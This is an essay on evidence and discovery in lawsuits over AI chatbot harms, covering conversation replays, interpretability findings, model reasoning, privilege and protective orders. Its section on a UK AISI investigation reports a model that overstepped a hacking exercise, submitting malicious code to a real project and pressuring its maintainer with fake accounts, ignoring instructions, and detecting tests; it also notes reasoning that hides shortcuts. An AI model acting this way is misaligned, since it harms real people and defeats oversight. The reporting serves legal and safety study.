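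Query access lets an expert vary the inputs, which someone with a record of only one conversation cannot do. The Wisconsin Supreme Court overlooked this difference in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a criminal case about COMPAS, a secret program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court thought it was enough that Loomis could see his own answers and score, and that earlier studies had found the program reasonably accurate. Cen and colleagues object that no one can tell from one set of inputs and outputs whether the score came from facts about Loomis or from patterns in the groups he belonged to.

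A lab may object that an expert could use the answers to train a rival model, or could find a way around the filters that later leaks. A few thousand answers about suicide would do little to help a competitor train a model, and the judge can limit the number of queries and forbid the expert to share the results.

In most harm cases, the expert needs to test a frozen copy of the version the user had, not the current chatbot. If the lab has withdrawn that version, it must load it onto its machines again. Sixteen AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each could hold a model with a trillion weights. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 100 hours of testing would cost $4,800. The engineers' time to restore the old software would probably cost more, but neither amount looks excessive in a wrongful death case.

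If the parties disagree about the expense, the judge can order a small sample first. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employment case, the judge used a sample of old backup tapes to estimate how useful the rest would be, and later made the plaintiff pay part of the cost of restoring the rest. A judge could order 50 test runs of a model and decide on further runs after seeing the results.

Some questions require activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer (invented but plausible figures) produces two megabytes of activations for each word or part of a word. A conversation of 1,300 such pieces would produce 2.6 gigabytes, so the expert should ask for activations from particular layers at particular points in the conversation.

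Activations can also reveal how the lab built the model, including the number and size of its layers, details that many companies keep secret. The expert could write the analysis software and let the lab run it on an isolated machine, but the lab would then learn what the expert was looking for. To avoid that, the judge could appoint a special master, a neutral person who handles a technical part of the case, to check what leaves the machine.

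Labs will fight hardest over copies of the weights, because anyone who obtains them can run the model without the lab's filters and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Once the weights are stolen, the lab cannot get them back. Cen and colleagues expect that a request for weights would usually fail even their own test for access.

An expert seldom needs to take away a copy of the model, because the lab can let the expert run it, record its activations and alter them on the lab's own machines. But the conditions have to be workable. In *Pickett*, the judges rejected an inspection of DNA software that let the reviewer take only handwritten notes, and a court might reject similar terms for inspecting a model.

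Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama. An expert can download and study such a model without permission, so the parties instead dispute access to the system prompt, the filters and the exact version used in the product. If the defendant is a small company whose app runs on another firm's model, the plaintiff must subpoena the other firm under Rule 45, which also covers testing.

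### How a replay works

A replay runs a past conversation again under controlled conditions. The expert restores the model, system prompt and other settings the user had, loads the conversation through the user's last message before the harmful answer, and has the model answer that message many times. The expert then changes one thing, repeats the test and compares how often the model gives a harmful answer.

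Suppose the model gives a harmful answer in 60 of 200 runs (30%). The expert adds one sentence to the system prompt, telling the model to direct suicidal users to help, and harmful answers fall to 10 in 200 (5%). The drop is 25 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so chance is a very poor explanation for it.

This result helps the plaintiff prove causation. If the sentence cuts the rate of harmful answers from 30% to 5%, the chance that it would have prevented the harmful answer the user received is at least (30 − 5) ÷ 30, or about 83%. A plaintiff in a civil case needs to show only that a fact is more likely true than not. The plaintiff would still need evidence about the person to show that the answer led to the death.

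If the harmful answer appears in only one run in 10,000, the lab will call it a freak event. The user's log already proves that the model gave that answer, so the low rate matters mainly for deciding whether the lab should have foreseen it.

Experts can also misuse a replay. An expert who tries 50 useless changes will find two or three that by chance seem to make a difference, and could report only those. Both sides should agree in advance on the changes they will test and on what counts as a harmful answer.

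Replaying one message also cannot recreate a relationship that lasted for months. If the chatbot had answered differently in January, the user would have written different things in February. An expert could use another language model to play the user, but the other side would fairly object that nobody knows how closely it behaves like a distressed teenager.

Experts can compare versions of a model as well as prompts. Cen and colleagues describe such a comparison for copyright cases. If models released before an article appeared cannot reproduce it, but similar models released afterwards can, the later ones probably learned it from the article rather than arriving at the words by ordinary prediction.

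### A replay by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used a replay to investigate an incident in one of its tests. In July 2026, it had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that no harm resulted.

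During that run the model had written that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They restarted the task from a point just before the attack, using a summary of the model's earlier work. A simulator with no internet connection answered all the model's commands. They then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise.

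Correcting the mistake did not reduce the attack rate, as it should have if the mistake had caused the attack. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the investigators observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

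The same comparison, run on a product, would show a plaintiff that missing information did not cause the model's failure and that a plain instruction would have prevented most of it. A lab that had tried giving the model better facts, but not the instruction, could not say that it had tried every easy fix.

The investigators also stopped the replay and asked the model directly about the attack. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it behaved no differently when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models tested this way often attacked in situations where they had answered that it would harm real people, though for some of them this mismatch between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. A lawyer who asks a chatbot in front of the jury whether it would ever encourage suicide will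 therefore learn very little about what it does in a long conversation.

A defence expert could object that this replay began from a summary instead of the full record, and that simulated results replaced real ones. Models sometimes notice a simulation, and the investigators left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it suspected one too often.

The same problem affects a lab that wants to show its newer version is safe. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, so the investigators could not tell how much of the improvement was real. They also lacked the information about training that they needed to explain the behaviour. A plaintiff who wants to prove why training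 produced the behaviour would need training records as well as a replay.

The access arrangements that UK AISI and Anthropic agreed on may be a useful example for judges. A few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. Each organisation published its own analysis, and UK AISI gave METR the transcripts and relevant access for an independent review. A judge could order much the same arrangements in a lawsuit, though the parties would be less friendly.

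### Probes, features and interventions

A replay covers only a model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside the model, and lawyers may offer its findings as evidence. The rulings by Wang, Illman, Hixson and Ray concerned records and code, so they give little guidance on how a judge should treat such findings.

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something about a text from the model's activations. To build one, a researcher might collect 1,000 conversations with suicidal users and 1,000 with other users, record the activations for each, and find the multipliers that best separate the two groups. The score for a new conversation is

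score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b,

where each a is an activation, each w is its multiplier and b is a constant. A high score means that the activations resemble those from the suicidal group. It does not mean that the model uses this information when it chooses an answer.

A feature is a recurring pattern of activations that researchers have matched to a concept, such as flattery or a particular city. They often find features by training a second model to break the activations down into a long list of patterns, only a few of which are active at once.

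Probes and features show correlation. To test causation, a researcher strengthens, weakens or switches off a pattern while the model is running and sees whether the answer changes. In the invented replay above, an expert might weaken a flattery pattern and find that harmful answers fell from 60 in 200 to 12 in 200. The expert should also weaken some unrelated patterns by the same amount. If harmful answers fall just as far, the intervention has only disrupted the model.

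**Knowledge of a hazard.** The legal question is what the lab knew, not what information the model contained. A dated internal report on a probe that detected suicidal users would be strong evidence of that knowledge, especially if the lab never connected the probe to the product. A probe that the plaintiff's expert built two years later is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that someone could have built one by then.

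In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, in models with published weights. They chose neurons based on what activated each one and what it added to the output. Using these neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as methods that require extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than software trained on labelled examples.

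A plaintiff could cite this kind of work to argue that a safer design was possible, but a method published in November 2026 does not show what a lab could have done before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024. The plaintiff would also need to show that the change did not make the chatbot much worse at everything else.

A lab's testimony that it removed a dangerous ability from a model may deserve the same scrutiny. Shone and Dunlap examined methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An expert with access to the weights could check whether the ability is still there.

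An intervention is better evidence of causation than a probe because it can connect a pattern inside the model to the words the user read. But it will often add little to a replay. A jury can easily understand that adding one sentence to the system prompt would have prevented the answer. An expert who says that suppressing pattern 41,207 would have prevented it has to explain what the pattern is and why the lab should have known about it. Interpretability becomes more useful when the lab blames the user's prompts and the plaintiff blames something the model learned in training.

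### Why a "deception" feature does not show intent

Suppose an expert testifies that a feature labelled "deception" was active when the chatbot told a user that it loved him. Jurors would naturally take this as proof that the chatbot was lying.

A researcher or another language model writes the label to summarize the texts that activated the feature. A feature related to lying might be active when the model reads a detective novel, warns someone about a scam or discusses a cheating husband. The user may have brought up lying himself. To learn whether the feature affected the answer, the expert would have to weaken it and run the message again.

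Labels can also miss what a part of the model does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 that makes the word "John" more likely, both for the Gospel writer and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John.

A chatbot is not a defendant, so punitive damages depend on the state of mind of the people who run the company. No measurement of a model can prove that state of mind, even if the model's internal features are labeled perfectly. A sound finding that the model produced statements it internally represented as false could still support a design claim. Because the word "deception" in a feature's label may prejudice a jury, a judge could reasonably tell the expert to refer to the feature by its number.

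### Are neurons a sound basis for an explanation?

Researchers disagree about which parts of a model to explain. For years most of them thought individual neurons were a poor choice. One well-known neuron, for example, reacted to pictures of cats' faces and to pictures of the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have too few neurons to give each concept its own. Researchers therefore trained second models to separate the concepts.

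The second model is a weakness in court because it only approximates the product, and an opposing expert can train a different one and get a different list of features. An explanation in terms of the product's own neurons would be harder to dismiss.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Almost none of the neurons in the old image model's last layer were easy to understand. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

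Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, reached a compatible result by a different method. They looked at what each neuron contributed to the output and switched neurons off to test their conclusions. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. An expert who attributes a harmful answer to one neuron should therefore expect a hard cross-examination.

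The size of commercial models is another difficulty. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide the technical evidence for Cammarata's essay. For each word, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the active parts of one open model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons to stay within that limit, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many per word as the smallest, so an expert would have far more to explain.

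An average error can also hide the behavior a lawsuit is about. If a model encourages suicide in one conversation in 100,000, an explanation of the model could omit the cause and still predict nearly all of the model's words well. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether these techniques work on models whose designs are secret. A plaintiff's expert would therefore have to repeat the validation on the defendant's model, which is another reason to request the model's activations as well as its answers.

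At present, an intervention on the actual model could probably help a jury if it includes controls and shows a measured change in the model's answers. A feature label alone should carry very little weight.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out their reasoning in plain English before they answer, so a jury may read it as a confession. GPT-4o, the model in several of the suits against OpenAI, does not write out its reasoning in a separate stage, so this kind of evidence will matter more in cases about later models. Users often see only a summary of the reasoning, so a plaintiff should ask for the full text. The hearsay rule concerns statements by people, so a judge would probably focus on whether the reasoning is reliable.

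The UK AISI investigation gives some grounds for doubt. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue the task. In the runs where a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. The investigators relied heavily on this reasoning but warned that it was unclear how anyone could verify it.

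Training can also make the reasoning less reliable. If a lab penalises a model for writing about a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning the shortcut but keep taking it. Someone who checked only the reasoning would think the model's behaviour had improved.

A defendant lab may argue that its model's reasoning never mentioned keeping a vulnerable user in the conversation. This proves little, because models in the UK AISI runs often attacked without mentioning harm to real people. The plaintiff should ask whether the lab ever rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning, even by mistake, and which versions of the model this affected.

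An incriminating passage is more useful than the absence of one, but it also needs checking. If the model wrote that it should keep the user talking because of an instruction in the system prompt, an expert can remove the instruction and replay the conversation. If the harmful answers largely disappear, the plaintiff no longer has to rely on the model's explanation.

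## What can a lab withhold as privileged?

A lab can withhold its lawyers' advice and much of what it prepares because it expects a lawsuit. It generally can't withhold the results of a safety test, even one that a lawyer ordered, if it would have run the test anyway. Trade secrets get less protection than privileged material. A judge can order the lab to produce them, and can restrict who sees them.

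### Attorney-client privilege

Attorney-client privilege covers a communication between a client and a lawyer if they intended it to be confidential, kept it confidential, and made it to seek or give legal advice. The company claiming the privilege has to prove all of this.

Attorney-client privilege does not cover facts. Suppose an engineer finds that a model encourages self-harm in long conversations, and emails the company's lawyer to ask whether the lab must warn users. A family suing the lab can't read her email, but they can ask her under oath what she found. They can also obtain the test results she attached, because an existing document does not become privileged when somebody sends it to a lawyer.

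In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court drew this distinction between communications and facts. It also held that the privilege can cover ordinary employees as well as executives, so a junior tester's question to the legal department can be privileged.

Copying a lawyer into a message doesn't make it privileged, and neither does writing "privileged" at the top. If ten people argue about a release date and the only lawyer among them says nothing, nobody has sought or given legal advice. In September 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims over 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse", and their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand for a withheld document, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

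A company must list the documents it withholds in a privilege log, with enough detail for the other side to assess each claim. A plaintiff should look for entries that name no lawyer, and should ask for attachments separately.

Many messages have both a legal and a business purpose, and courts disagree about when these are privileged. The federal appeals court for the western states asks which purpose was primary (*In re Grand Jury*, 2021). The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., protects a message if legal advice was one of its significant purposes (*In re Kellogg Brown & Root*, 2014). California's state courts look at the dominant purpose of the whole relationship between client and lawyer. Their judges generally can't read a document to decide whether it is privileged (*Costco v. Superior Court*, 2009).

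OpenAI should therefore find it easier to withhold its lawyers' messages in the San Francisco cases than it would under federal privilege law. It may have the same advantage against the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, although they sued in federal court, because federal judges apply state privilege law to claims that arise under state law.

The difference between the two systems affected the testimony of Jason Sattizahn, the former Meta researcher. Plaintiffs wanted him to testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. A state judge in Los Angeles, Carolyn Kuhl, restricted his testimony. In August 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude all of it from a federal trial brought by four states, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business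 advice, which is not privileged. But she protected one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion, and she doubted that Sattizahn's virtual reality research was relevant.

By her reasoning, a lawyer who tells a lab's red team to drop a category of prompts is helping to run the research, while one who explains that the results may create a duty to warn users is giving legal advice. She added that even if a lawyer's instruction to change a report is privileged, the researcher can usually testify about what the report said before the change.

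### Sorting a document line by line

A judge can treat some parts of a document as privileged and others as open. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* (2025) in *Kadrey v. Meta* covers an internal Meta compliance record with entries by several people. The authors suing Meta argued that the record had a single primary purpose and that none of it was privileged. Judge Hixson read the record privately and disagreed, because different people had written the entries for different purposes.

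Hixson let Meta black out the entries in which its lawyers gave legal advice. Meta had also blacked out entries that an employee who was not a lawyer wrote after changing the record's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW". Hixson ordered Meta to reveal those because the employee was only carrying out a business policy and had neither asked for legal advice nor passed it on.

A lab's launch approval may well have the same structure, with comments from engineers, managers and lawyers in one file. Under Hixson's approach, a plaintiff would get a safety engineer's objection to the launch and a manager's reply, but not the lawyer's opinion of the legal risk. A plaintiff who receives a file with every comment blacked out should ask the judge to review each comment this way.

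### Work product

A party claiming work-product protection has to prove that it prepared the document because it expected litigation, as Vinson & Elkins' *Review of Attorney-Client Privilege, Work Product Doctrine, and the Crime-Fraud Exception* points out. Many federal courts ask whether the company would have created the document in much the same form if it had not expected a lawsuit. If so, the document is not protected as work product, even if a lawyer thought it might be useful in court.

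Work-product protection is also easier to overcome than attorney-client privilege. A plaintiff can obtain factual work product by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Suppose a lab's lawyers ordered tests on a model after a death, and the lab later deleted the model. Nobody could repeat those tests, so the family would have a strong argument for getting the raw results, but almost no chance of getting the lawyers' analysis of them.

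California's rule is broader in one respect, because it can protect a lawyer's work even when nobody expects a lawsuit. The lab would still have to show that a test was part of the lawyer's work and not ordinary product development.

A lab employee who asks a public chatbot, without a lawyer's direction, whether a bad test result could lead to a lawsuit probably gets neither attorney-client privilege nor work product protection for the exchange. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) describes a New York decision about a defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude. Judge Jed Rakoff found that neither protection applied because the exchanges were not confidential and no lawyer had directed them.

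### Red teaming commissioned by lawyers

A lab might try to protect its red teaming by having a law firm hire the testers and receive their report. It would argue that the lawyers needed technical help to give legal advice. This argument comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's finances.

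I know of no ruling that tests this argument on AI red teaming. The closest comparison is the report that a company commissions after hackers steal its customers' data. A law firm usually hires the security experts, and customers who sue then ask for the report. Companies lost three well-known disputes of this kind.

Capital One already had the security firm Mandiant on retainer to respond to incidents when it discovered a large breach in 2019. Its lawyers then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work, but required Mandiant to send its report to the lawyers first. About 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm later received copies. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to produce the report because the company had not shown that it would have commissioned a very different one without the lawsuits.

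In *Wengui v. Clark Hill* (2021), the law firm Clark Hill claimed that it had run two investigations after hackers attacked it, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers. But the business investigation had produced no report comparable to the one consultants wrote for the lawyers. Clark Hill had also shared the consultants' report with its managers, its technical staff and the FBI, and the report contained pages of advice on improving security. Judge James Boasberg concluded that the firm had really wanted the consultants' expertise in security, not help in obtaining legal advice.

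In a 2021 case, a judge ordered Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores in Pennsylvania, to hand over a consultants' report that the company claimed was privileged. Its lawyers had hired the consultants to find out whether a data breach had happened and how far it had spread. The company's representative undermined the claim by testifying that he had not been expecting lawsuits at the time.

Companies have sometimes won disputes over privilege. After its 2013 data breach, Target ran two separate investigations, one to learn how the attack happened and one to inform its lawyers. In 2015, a federal judge in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the material from the lawyers' investigation, noting that the plaintiffs could learn the facts from the other one.

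These cases suggest that a lab is unlikely to be able to withhold red teaming it does before a release, no matter who signs the testers' contract. If the lab has published a policy promising such tests, it will struggle to argue that it ran them only because it feared a lawsuit. Its claim of privilege is much stronger if its lawyers commission experiments after a family sues, have a separate team replay the user's conversation, and don't share the results with the engineers who improve the product.

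Testing after a serious incident but before any lawsuit is harder to classify, because the lab wants both to fix the model and to prepare for a claim. A plaintiff should ask the lab's corporate representative whether the same testers had worked for the lab before, which budget paid them, who received the report, and whether engineers used it to change the model. The plaintiff should also ask whether the lab has any other account of what went wrong. If not, a judge is likely to suspect that the lawyers' report was the lab's ordinary investigation of the incident.

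The lab's best counterargument is the *Kellogg Brown & Root* decision. The court protected records of the legal department's internal investigation into possible fraud, even though federal regulations required the company to have a compliance programme. A lab could argue that privilege also covers tests its lawyers needed to advise on a new safety law. But Boasberg had to follow that decision in the Clark Hill case and still ordered production, so a lab would need evidence that its lawyers actually used the tests to give advice.

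### Is there a privilege for honest self-criticism?

Labs could also argue that they need confidentiality to examine their own failures honestly. Some American courts have recognised a privilege for "self-critical analysis" on this ground. The privilege is usually traced to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings that reviewed patients' treatment.

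The self-critical analysis privilege, which would protect a company's candid internal reviews from disclosure, is a poor basis for withholding AI safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to apply it to a shipping company's routine safety reviews. The judges reasoned that companies already have good reasons to look for hazards, including avoiding lawsuits over accidents. California's state courts are even less receptive because the state's evidence code does not let judges create new privileges. A state appeals court rejected this one in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996).

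A legislature could create a privilege for AI safety reviews, as many states have done for hospital peer review. This section covers what labs can withhold now, not whether such a privilege would lead them to investigate more.

### Sharing findings with outside evaluators

Most test results that a lab shares with an outside evaluator such as METR were never privileged, so sharing them waives no privilege. A confidentiality agreement with the evaluator does not make them privileged, though it may limit what the evaluator can publish.

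Sharing matters more when the material includes legal advice, because a company normally loses attorney-client privilege by voluntarily showing the advice to an outsider, such as an independent evaluator. The lab might argue that the evaluator was helping its lawyers or worked so closely with the company that it was effectively an employee. That argument is harder to make when public statements describe the evaluator as independent.

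Sharing a document is less likely to forfeit work-product protection than attorney-client privilege. A company generally loses work-product protection only if it discloses the material to an opponent or makes it substantially more likely that an opponent will get it. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington held that Dow Chemical had kept the protection when it showed tax-litigation material to its independent auditor, because the auditor was not Dow's opponent and had a duty of confidentiality. A lab could make the same argument if it shared a report with an evaluator who had promised to keep it secret, but not if the evaluator was free to publish it.

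Government bodies are riskier recipients because most federal appeals courts do not let a company show privileged advice to a government agency and still withhold it from private plaintiffs. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the West, rejected this selective disclosure even under a confidentiality agreement. A lab that wants to cooperate with regulators can reduce the risk by giving them test results without its lawyers' comments.

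### Meta's lawyers and its research on teenagers

Under the crime-fraud exception, legal advice loses its protection when a client uses it to further a crime or fraud. For example, in a civil suit against the drug maker Teva, a federal judge in Kansas read 46 documents privately and then ordered the company to produce passages it had blacked out (Berman 2025, *Definition and Application the Crime-Fraud Exception to A-C Privilege*).

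A plaintiff does not need much evidence to get such a private reading in federal court. In an earlier stage of *Kadrey*, the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge* called the bar "relatively low". Proving that the exception applies is harder. Hixson later refused to apply it to the compliance record because Meta had created the record after the alleged crime, the mass distribution of pirated books, was over.

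The dispute that matters most to AI labs is whether the exception covers lawyers' advice to change safety research. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 for allegedly deceiving consumers about its platforms' harm to teenagers. Meta produced four documents in discovery, dated November 2022 to July 2023, and then demanded them back as privileged. When the documents were written, Meta was already facing the large federal litigation over the same subject.

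According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* of 23 October 2025, all four communications were between Meta researchers and were about what the company's lawyers had advised. Two recorded advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third was about efforts to block or redesign research on mental health harms, and the fourth was about a planned presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Judge Yvonne Williams noted that the lawyers had used words such as "remove," "block" and "limit".

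The District first argued that Meta had given up its privilege when its president of global affairs denied, in a 2021 interview, that the company buried research it disliked. The District also argued that researchers had contradicted the documents in their depositions. Williams rejected both arguments because neither the executive nor the researchers had revealed specific legal advice. At least under this ruling, a lab can promote its safety research in public without giving up privilege.

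But she applied the crime-fraud exception, relying on earlier decisions that extend it to other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". She thought there was probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice in order to "obfuscate its potential liability". She emphasised in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta had done so.

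Meta told reporters that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). Meta asked Williams to reconsider. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that she refused in January 2026, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the documents.

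Two California courts reached the opposite result on the same four documents within ten days of that refusal. Judge Peter Kang, who supervises discovery in the federal litigation, ruled for Meta on 12 January. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes his reasoning at length. Kang agreed that a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence could lose its protection. But he found that Meta still had the versions of the study and the presentation from before and after the lawyers' advice. He ordered Meta to produce them, so the plaintiffs could see every change for themselves. (Berman cites the ruling with a June date, but a brief filed in January already quotes it.)

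Three days later, a Los Angeles court held that advice on the direction of research and on whether to publish it is privileged as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. In an order dated 18 May and made public in June, Kang again refused to apply the exception, this time to messages in which lawyers had urged changes to a slide deck. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that he did order Meta to produce the original deck.

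Meta also asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals to overrule Williams, and in July 2026 the court refused. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court's standard, under which Meta could win only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that it had used legal advice to further a fraud. The refusal left Williams's orders in force, but the appeals judges might not have made the same decision themselves.

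### Why the courts disagreed about Meta

The courts applied different law. Williams needed only probable cause, and she could also apply the exception to misconduct short of crime or fraud. In federal courts in the western states, a plaintiff seeking outright disclosure in a civil case must show that the exception more likely than not applies. California's evidence code mentions only crime and fraud, so the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco could not rely on Williams's broader category.

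The judges also considered different evidence. Kang considered sworn statements from Meta employees denying that they had destroyed anything, according to *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, filed in support of Meta. The groups complain that Williams refused to consider such statements. They also say her January order gave a new reason for applying the exception, namely that the messages were "direct evidence" of consumer fraud.

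The business groups have a good point about Williams's standard, because a broad reading of "obfuscate" could cover almost any advice about legal risk. Lawyers routinely tell employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion and not to write "this is negligence" in a casual note. Such advice makes a later lawsuit against the company harder to win.

Kang's approach gives a plaintiff most of what she needs when a lawyer has edited existing research. The original version shows what the researchers found, and comparing it with the final version shows what was cut. The approach helps much less when a lawyer blocks a study before it starts, because there is no earlier version to produce. If an AI lab's lawyers cancelled a planned test of how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers, a family suing the lab could get the test plan but not the legal advice behind the cancellation.

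Kang ruled that the plaintiffs could ask again if Meta failed to produce the earlier versions, if those versions turned out not to exist, or if the four documents became public in another court. OpenAI faces the same risk in the nine state suits, where one judge's ruling could expose a document that other judges have protected.

### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

OpenAI's dispute over its deleted datasets shows how a company can put its privilege at risk by explaining its actions badly. In 2018, an employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis. OpenAI made them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted them in mid-2022. Authors suing the company want to know why it deleted them, because if it did so for fear of liability, that could help prove it knowingly broke the law.

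OpenAI's explanation changed several times. In March 2024, its lawyers told the authors in a letter that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025, its associate general counsel, Michael Trinh, testified that lawyers had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel told him not to answer further questions about it. That June, the company withdrew the letter and replaced it with a version that did not mention non-use. By July, it said it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

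Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that Judge Wang ordered OpenAI on 1 October 2025 to produce most of the internal messages it had withheld, finding that they did not qualify as legal advice. They included Slack messages and emails about training, the deletion of the Library Genesis material, and plans to acquire more books.

On 24 November she went further and held that OpenAI had given up privilege over its 2022 communications with lawyers about the deletion. She reasoned that OpenAI had disclosed one of the supposedly privileged reasons, made a "moving target" of its claims, and put its own state of mind in dispute by denying that it infringed copyright willfully. She also ordered depositions of its in-house lawyers, according to Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved*.

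OpenAI objected to Judge Stein. At a hearing in January 2026 he said its changing position was "not a good look", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports. On 6 February he nevertheless set aside the November order. Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026) rejects each of Wang's three reasons:

- The statement about non-use did not reveal what any lawyer had advised, so it could not give up the privilege.
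- OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers, despite some "inartful" wording and an improper instruction to Trinh not to answer a question about facts.
- Denying an accusation of willful infringement is different from claiming to have acted in good faith. A company puts its lawyers' advice in dispute only when it relies on its own belief that its conduct was legal.

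Stein agreed with Wang that the crime-fraud exception did not apply, partly because OpenAI had recovered and produced copies of the datasets, though the authors say the copies are incomplete. He left her October order in place, which concerned messages that were not legal advice.

To get this ruling, OpenAI had to promise not to defend itself by saying that it believed its conduct was lawful. It can still offer other facts to rebut the accusation of willfulness.

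A lab facing punitive damages over a death would have a similar choice. An executive could testify, without exposing any legal advice, that test results had persuaded her the model was safe. But if she defended the launch by saying the legal department had considered it lawful, the family would have a strong argument for seeing what the lawyers had told her.

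## How do protective orders work, and when does the evidence become public?

A lab usually has to hand over secret documents that aren't privileged, but the judge issues a protective order limiting who may read them and how those readers may use them. Most evidence in a lawsuit never goes beyond those readers. The public sees a document only if one side files it in court or uses it at trial, and the judge does not seal it.

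Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge, for good cause, to order that a trade secret "not be revealed or be revealed only in a specified way". Judges usually restrict disclosure rather than refuse it, because a trade secret loses its value when competitors learn it, and a bereaved family's lawyer can read it without telling competitors. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court observed that trade secrets have no absolute privilege.

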